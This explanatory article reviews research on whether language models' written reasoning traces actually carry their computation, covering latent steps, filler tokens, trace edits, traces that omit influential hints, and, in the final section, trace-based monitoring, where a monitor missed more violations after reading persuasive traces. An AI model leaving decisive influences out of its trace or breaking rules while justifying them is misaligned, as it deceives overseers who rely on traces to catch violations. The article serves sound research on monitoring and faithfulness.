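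They also used edits of this kind to improve accuracy on mathematics problems by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The largest gain was about 24 more correct answers on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K. The accuracies they list for tuning the edits on validation problems, including the baseline, match their test accuracies to the decimal, so the tuning may have used the test problems. They also did not compare the gains with those from random edits of the same size, which is the usual control.

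### Can the findings carry over to written reasoning?

When Chang and colleagues gave a model the latent steps from a different problem, 2.5 per cent of its answers changed, compared with 95.0 per cent when they gave it the written reasoning from a different problem. They still argue that latent steps transfer a "reasoning plan" better, because 48.3 per cent of the latent transplants moved the model towards the other problem's answer, compared with 30.0 per cent of the written ones. If the 48.3 per cent counts the direction of even tiny shifts, about half would be expected by chance. Some of the 95.0 per cent may also have changed because the model copied from the end of the borrowed written reasoning.

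Together with Jin and colleagues' finding that the model that wrote its steps followed edits far more often, this makes it risky to apply conclusions about latent steps to written ones. A written "30" stays in the text, so the model can read it again at every later position even if a hidden state has been damaged, while a latent step has no such backup. Most of the models here were also small and trained for a single task, and their six steps leave much less room than a trace of several hundred tokens.

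These methods transfer to models that write out their reasoning more easily than the results do. For those models, it works just as well to edit a question so that a program can confirm the new answer, and to use states from another problem as a control. Testing training checkpoints could be especially useful, because a finished model whose answers don't depend on its trace may have relied on it earlier in training, and finding when that changed would narrow down the cause.

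## Whether the written trace does the computing

Coconut and CODI can work through part of a problem without writing anything, and the hidden states of an ordinary language model might also hold intermediate results that it never writes down.

### Three accounts of why a trace helps

In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang distinguishes three explanations of why models answer better after writing a trace. The first is that the reasoning takes place in the hidden-state trajectory, and the text shows only part of it. The second is that the reasoning takes place in the written steps, and hidden states matter because the model uses them to produce and read those steps. The third is that the benefit comes from extra serial computation, meaning more operations performed one after another, and the form of those operations is secondary.

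The accounts lead to different predictions:

| If the gain comes mainly from | A false number in the trace | A change to hidden states, with the text intact | The same number of meaningless tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state trajectories | Little effect, unless it alters the states that carry the result | A specific change in the answer, even if the text omits that step | Part of the gain, if the model can use the extra positions |
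| The written trace | The answer follows the false number | Little lasting effect, because the model can reread the text | No gain |
| Extra serial computation | Little effect, because the length stays the same | Little effect beyond general damage | Most of the gain |

The first two accounts are harder to separate than they appear in the table. Text can affect the answer only through hidden states, so changing the right state can change the answer under either account. The accounts differ on whether the information must pass through written words.

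### Wang's case for hidden states

Wang relies partly on published work. Probes can often read an answer from a model's states before it appears in the text. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt found in 2024 that probes for facts about a described situation could stay accurate even when the model's output was biased. Other researchers have raised models' accuracy without written reasoning by steering a few internal features. Wang argues that extra computation alone cannot explain why particular states matter so much, and that the written-trace account cannot explain why ordinary traces are so often unfaithful.

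On three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, Wang also compared the best text-based method, the best hidden-state method and the best method that only adds computation for each task. All three used about the same amount of computation. Hidden-state methods led by 1.9 points on GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected version of the grade-school word problems. Text-based methods led by 2.3 points on HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several documents, and added computation led by 3.4 points on MATH. No method clearly led on a set of programming problems. Wang concludes that hidden states should be the default object of study, with exceptions for tasks like HotpotQA and MATH.

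The design favoured some of these winners. Success in the HotpotQA test depended on an explicit retrieval plan, so an advantage for written text is unsurprising. Wang also generated tasks in several versions. He describes the "ordinary" version of an arithmetic task as having "latent carry states only", while another version has a written trace that a program checks. GSM8K-Platinum had no such requirement and is the fairest test, but the best way to improve a model is not necessarily the way it normally reasons.

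A second experiment addresses normal reasoning more directly. Wang identified a part of the hidden states that seemed to carry the solution. On GSM8K-Platinum, corrupting the text while keeping this part hurt performance 4.9 points less than removing this part while keeping the text. On HotpotQA, it hurt performance 1.9 points more. But if the preserved states come from a run on the intact text, preserving them also preserves some of the text's influence. The result also depends on how severe each kind of damage was. It supports the view that the model needs these states, but it doesn't show that the model could have done without the text.

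### What a written token adds

The argument that the written trace does the computing starts from the generation loop, which Levy and colleagues compare to working at a whiteboard. The question and the model's weights never change, so in free-running generation the only new content carried from one pass to the next is the tokens the model has chosen.

When a model attends to earlier hidden states, information still moves only up through the layers. A result that first appears after layer 20 can return to layer 1 only by influencing the choice of a token. A long enough chain of steps, each depending on the one before, therefore has to pass through the text.

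The trace can be part of the computation in this way without describing it. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can calculate each one from all the earlier ones:

$$C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i\, C_{n-1-i}$$

The program uses 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 to compute 42, but that list gives little indication of how. Another program could use the rule $C_n = \frac{4n-2}{n+1}\,C_{n-1}$, which needs only the last number, and leave the same trace. Changing the 5 to a 6 in the text would distinguish the two, because the first program would then give 44 as the next number, while the second would still give 42.

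The written numbers might not have their usual meaning. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that adds 10 to every number it writes and subtracts 10 from every number it reads. Its trace would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and it would work just as well. They offer this as a possibility in principle, and suggest that training on ordinary language may incline models to use words in their ordinary sense. Edits can also test whether a model uses a number's usual meaning. A model that reads "15 × 2 = 32" and goes on to 78 is treating the 32 as thirty-two.

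### Dots in place of steps

To separate the effect of the written steps from that of the extra computation, researchers replace the trace with a fixed filler sequence, such as dots or the numbers from 1 to 100. The model then has extra positions to compute at, but no written steps.

Filler tokens such as dots add only parallel computation, while written steps also let the model perform more operations in sequence. A dot is the same token whatever the model has computed so far, so it cannot carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom. Successes with filler are therefore evidence about parallel computation, although Wang counts them as support for the serial-computation account. For the same reason, a failure with filler would not refute that account.

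Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, note that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler tokens than when they answered directly. More recent models can benefit. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* reports that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45 to 51 per cent on fairly easy competition mathematics.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, compared 13 models. They gave each model ten solved examples, then made it answer at once or after the numbers from 1 to 100. One task was arithmetic with five to seven nested operations, and the other was multiplying four-digit numbers. These are the accuracies for six of the models:

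| Model | Arithmetic, direct | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, direct | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 91.7% | 65.7% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

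The 30-point gain for Opus 4.6 is less reliable than the others. Experimenters cannot put filler into the model's reply through its interface, and Baherwani and colleagues warn that this may have made the sample of answers unrepresentative. The same applies to GPT-5.2.

Filler sequences of the same length did not all help Qwen3-235B equally, which suggests that extra positions are not all that matters. On multiplication, counting gave no benefit but some other sequences did, and the best ones changed with the number of examples in the prompt. In one setting, filler still helped when Baherwani and colleagues stopped it from attending to the question. The model cannot have been working on the problem at those positions, so the filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how attention was distributed. They also note that filler helps much less than written reasoning on the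 same problems.

There is better evidence that models sometimes work on the problem while they process filler. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 small systems of equations, and adding filler dots raised its accuracy from 31 to 61 per cent. They then took pairs of problems with the same arithmetic but a different intermediate value, and copied the cached vectors at the dots from one problem into the other. This changed 34.7 per cent of the answers, and in 6.4 per cent of cases the model gave the other problem's answer. The hidden states at the dots therefore held information about the particular problem, even though the dots were the same in both.

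Brauer and colleagues also applied the output matrix to the hidden states to see where each intermediate value became readable. When the model answered directly, the values appeared one after another through the layers at the answer position. With filler dots, they appeared in the same order through the layers but were spread across the dot positions. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. This is consistent with the model computing each step when it is about to write it, although this method favours words the model is about to produce.

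On these tasks, hidden states can carry intermediate results without any words, as Wang's preferred account predicts. But the model arranged the computation differently when it wrote the steps, so its success with dots is weak evidence about what happens during ordinary written reasoning.

### Hard problems need more than one pass

Filler helps most on problems that a model can almost solve without a trace, and models can still solve only short problems that way. Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* estimates that Opus 4.5, without writing out its reasoning, solves half of the problems that would take a typical entrant in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, about 3.5 minutes. The figure is rough because Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human solving times. This time horizon had been doubling about every nine months.

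In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues drew a hopeful conclusion from this kind of limit. They argued that traces had misled readers in cases where the model could answer without them and wrote a justification afterwards. When a task requires the trace, they concluded, the model has to reason in the open, and a reader should be able to follow. This conclusion conflates several properties that a trace can have separately.

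### Used, true and complete

In the egg problem, the model uses its trace if the answer depends on the trace's contents. The trace describes the computation accurately if the model did multiply 15 by 2, subtract 6 and multiply by 3. It mentions every influence if nothing else, such as a remark in the prompt that the answer is probably 72, pushed the model towards 72.

None of these properties guarantees the others. The Catalan programs use their traces, but the traces do not describe what the programs do. A model could also do all three egg calculations in a single pass and then write them down accurately. The description would then be true, but the answer would not depend on it. Planted mistakes test whether the model uses the trace, and planted cues test whether the trace mentions them. It is harder to test whether the trace accurately describes the computation, because the experimenter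 needs separate evidence of what the model computed.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, studied traces that may transmit an influence without mentioning it. They added a hint to multiple-choice questions, for example that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. The hinted option could be right or wrong, but it was always one the model had not chosen before. In three small models, at least 80 per cent of the traces that led to the hinted answer did not mention the hint.

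They then separated two routes by which the hint could act. Let $x$ be the question without the hint and $x_h$ the question with it, let $c$ and $c_h$ be the traces the model wrote for each, and let $p$ be the probability of the hinted answer:

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c) \qquad\qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

The indirect effect is the hint's influence on the answer through the written trace. It is measured by giving the model a trace written under the influence of the hint, without the hint itself. Traces written with the professor's hint made the hinted answer more likely on every dataset and in all three models, even though they did not mention the professor.

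This is good evidence that a model can use a trace that omits an influence. It is weaker evidence that the reasoning steps caused the effect, because the model could have copied an option named in a line near the end of the trace. Removing that line before moving the trace would show how much of the effect comes from the reasoning.

The balance between direct and indirect effects also varied with the hint. The indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked the suggested option, and the direct effect was larger when the answer appeared openly in the prompt's metadata. With a metadata hint in Qwen3-32B, the indirect effect was negative, so those traces made the hinted answer less likely.

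Zaman and Srivastava regard many such traces as incomplete rather than unfaithful. They sampled many traces per question from the models and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ traces mentions the hint. With the professor's hint, this chance was close to 90 per cent for one model at $k = 16$, but it barely changed as $k$ grew for the other two kinds of hint. They take this contrast as a sign that the measure detects more than luck.

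But if each trace independently has a probability $q$ of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of $k$ traces mentions it is $1 - (1-q)^k$. For 16 traces, that is 89 per cent when $q$ is 13 per cent, but only 3 per cent when $q$ is 0.2 per cent. Different rates of mention are enough to produce both curves. Errors in detecting mentions also add up over many traces, and only 36 per cent of the mentions their automatic judge reported were real. When they repeated two other tests using only traces with no words from the hint, their findings held. A person checking a model usually has one trace to read, so the rate for a single trace matters most.

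A trace can leave out influences even when the model could not have answered without it. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested four models on hard tasks such as diagnosing thyroid disease. They counted a trace as necessary if the model gave the target answer less than 1 per cent of the time without one. They then compared cases with and without one detail, such as the patient's sex. If the model reaches the target answer at rate $p_1$ with the detail and $p_0$ without it, the detail must have influenced at least this share of those answers:

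$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

If the rates are 50 and 40 per cent, for example, the share is at least a fifth. This assumes that including the detail does not make the model more likely to reach the answer for other reasons. On the diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the correct answers that needed a trace, and a clinical detail influenced at least 24 per cent. The traces almost never mentioned either influence.

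Bürger and colleagues explain how a model can need its trace to reach an answer, but not to handle every factor that influences the answer. To make a diagnosis, a model may need its trace to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but be able to take the patient's age into account in a single pass without it. They expect a trace to reveal an influence more reliably when the model has to spend many consecutive passes mainly on that influence.

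Their test of whether the trace is necessary compares answering after a trace with answering immediately. It rules out the possibility that the model had the answer before it began to write, but not the possibility that it needed only the extra token positions, regardless of what was written there. Replacing the trace with filler of equal length would be a useful further control, especially in models that benefit from filler.

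### Reading the four possible outcomes

An experiment that edits a trace and records both the hidden states and the answer has four possible outcomes. In the table, the trajectory counts as "changed" if the edit moved the hidden states further than a matched paraphrase did. The examples use the egg problem with a false 32 in its first step.

| Trajectory | Answer | Possible explanations | Test that separates them |
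|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | The model calculated from the 32; it copied a later number; the odd text disrupted it | Remove lines that state a final result, let the model continue, and check whether 78 is more common than other wrong answers |
| Changed | Same | The model corrected the error; it took the answer from the question; 72 became less likely but stayed on top | Follow the probabilities of 72 and 78 after each step, and compare them with those from the question alone |
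| Not changed | Changed | The measure missed the layer, position or direction that matters; two answers were almost tied | Measure the last-layer state at the answer position, and check the margin in the original run |
| Not changed | Same | The model does not use the step; it has the same information elsewhere; the edit left the useful part intact | On a problem the model cannot solve without a trace, change the result that the next step needs, together with every copy of it |

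A changed trajectory alone does not favour any of Wang's three accounts, because new words alter the hidden states under all three. A change to the predicted answer is much more informative. If the model changes its answer to 78 when no line of the trace states that number, it has very probably used the 32, which is hard to explain under the serial-computation account.

A model may still need its written trace when editing one step changes neither the trajectory nor the answer. Replacing the whole trace with filler of the same length tests this. If accuracy stays the same, the model didn't need the words for that problem. If accuracy falls to what the model gets when it answers directly, the trace matters even though the model could do without any one step.

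### Reading traces as a safety check

AI companies read traces to catch agents that cheat or break rules, but reading a trace can also make violations harder to catch. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) reports on a simulation in which the UK's AI Security Institute had one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, look for violations by another, GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the record of actions, and 51 per cent when it also read the full trace.

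OpenAI does not explain the difference or give the number of cases in its documentation. A plausible justification in the trace may have led the monitor to classify a forbidden action as acceptable. In other tests that Exame describes, reading the trace helped monitors find problems that the actions alone did not reveal.

A monitor mostly needs the trace to mention the relevant influence, and a model that uses its trace may still leave that influence out. Developers can check in advance where a trace offers the least protection by testing whether an agent can carry out a forbidden action when made to act immediately, without writing first. If it can, it has no need to reveal the plan in its trace.
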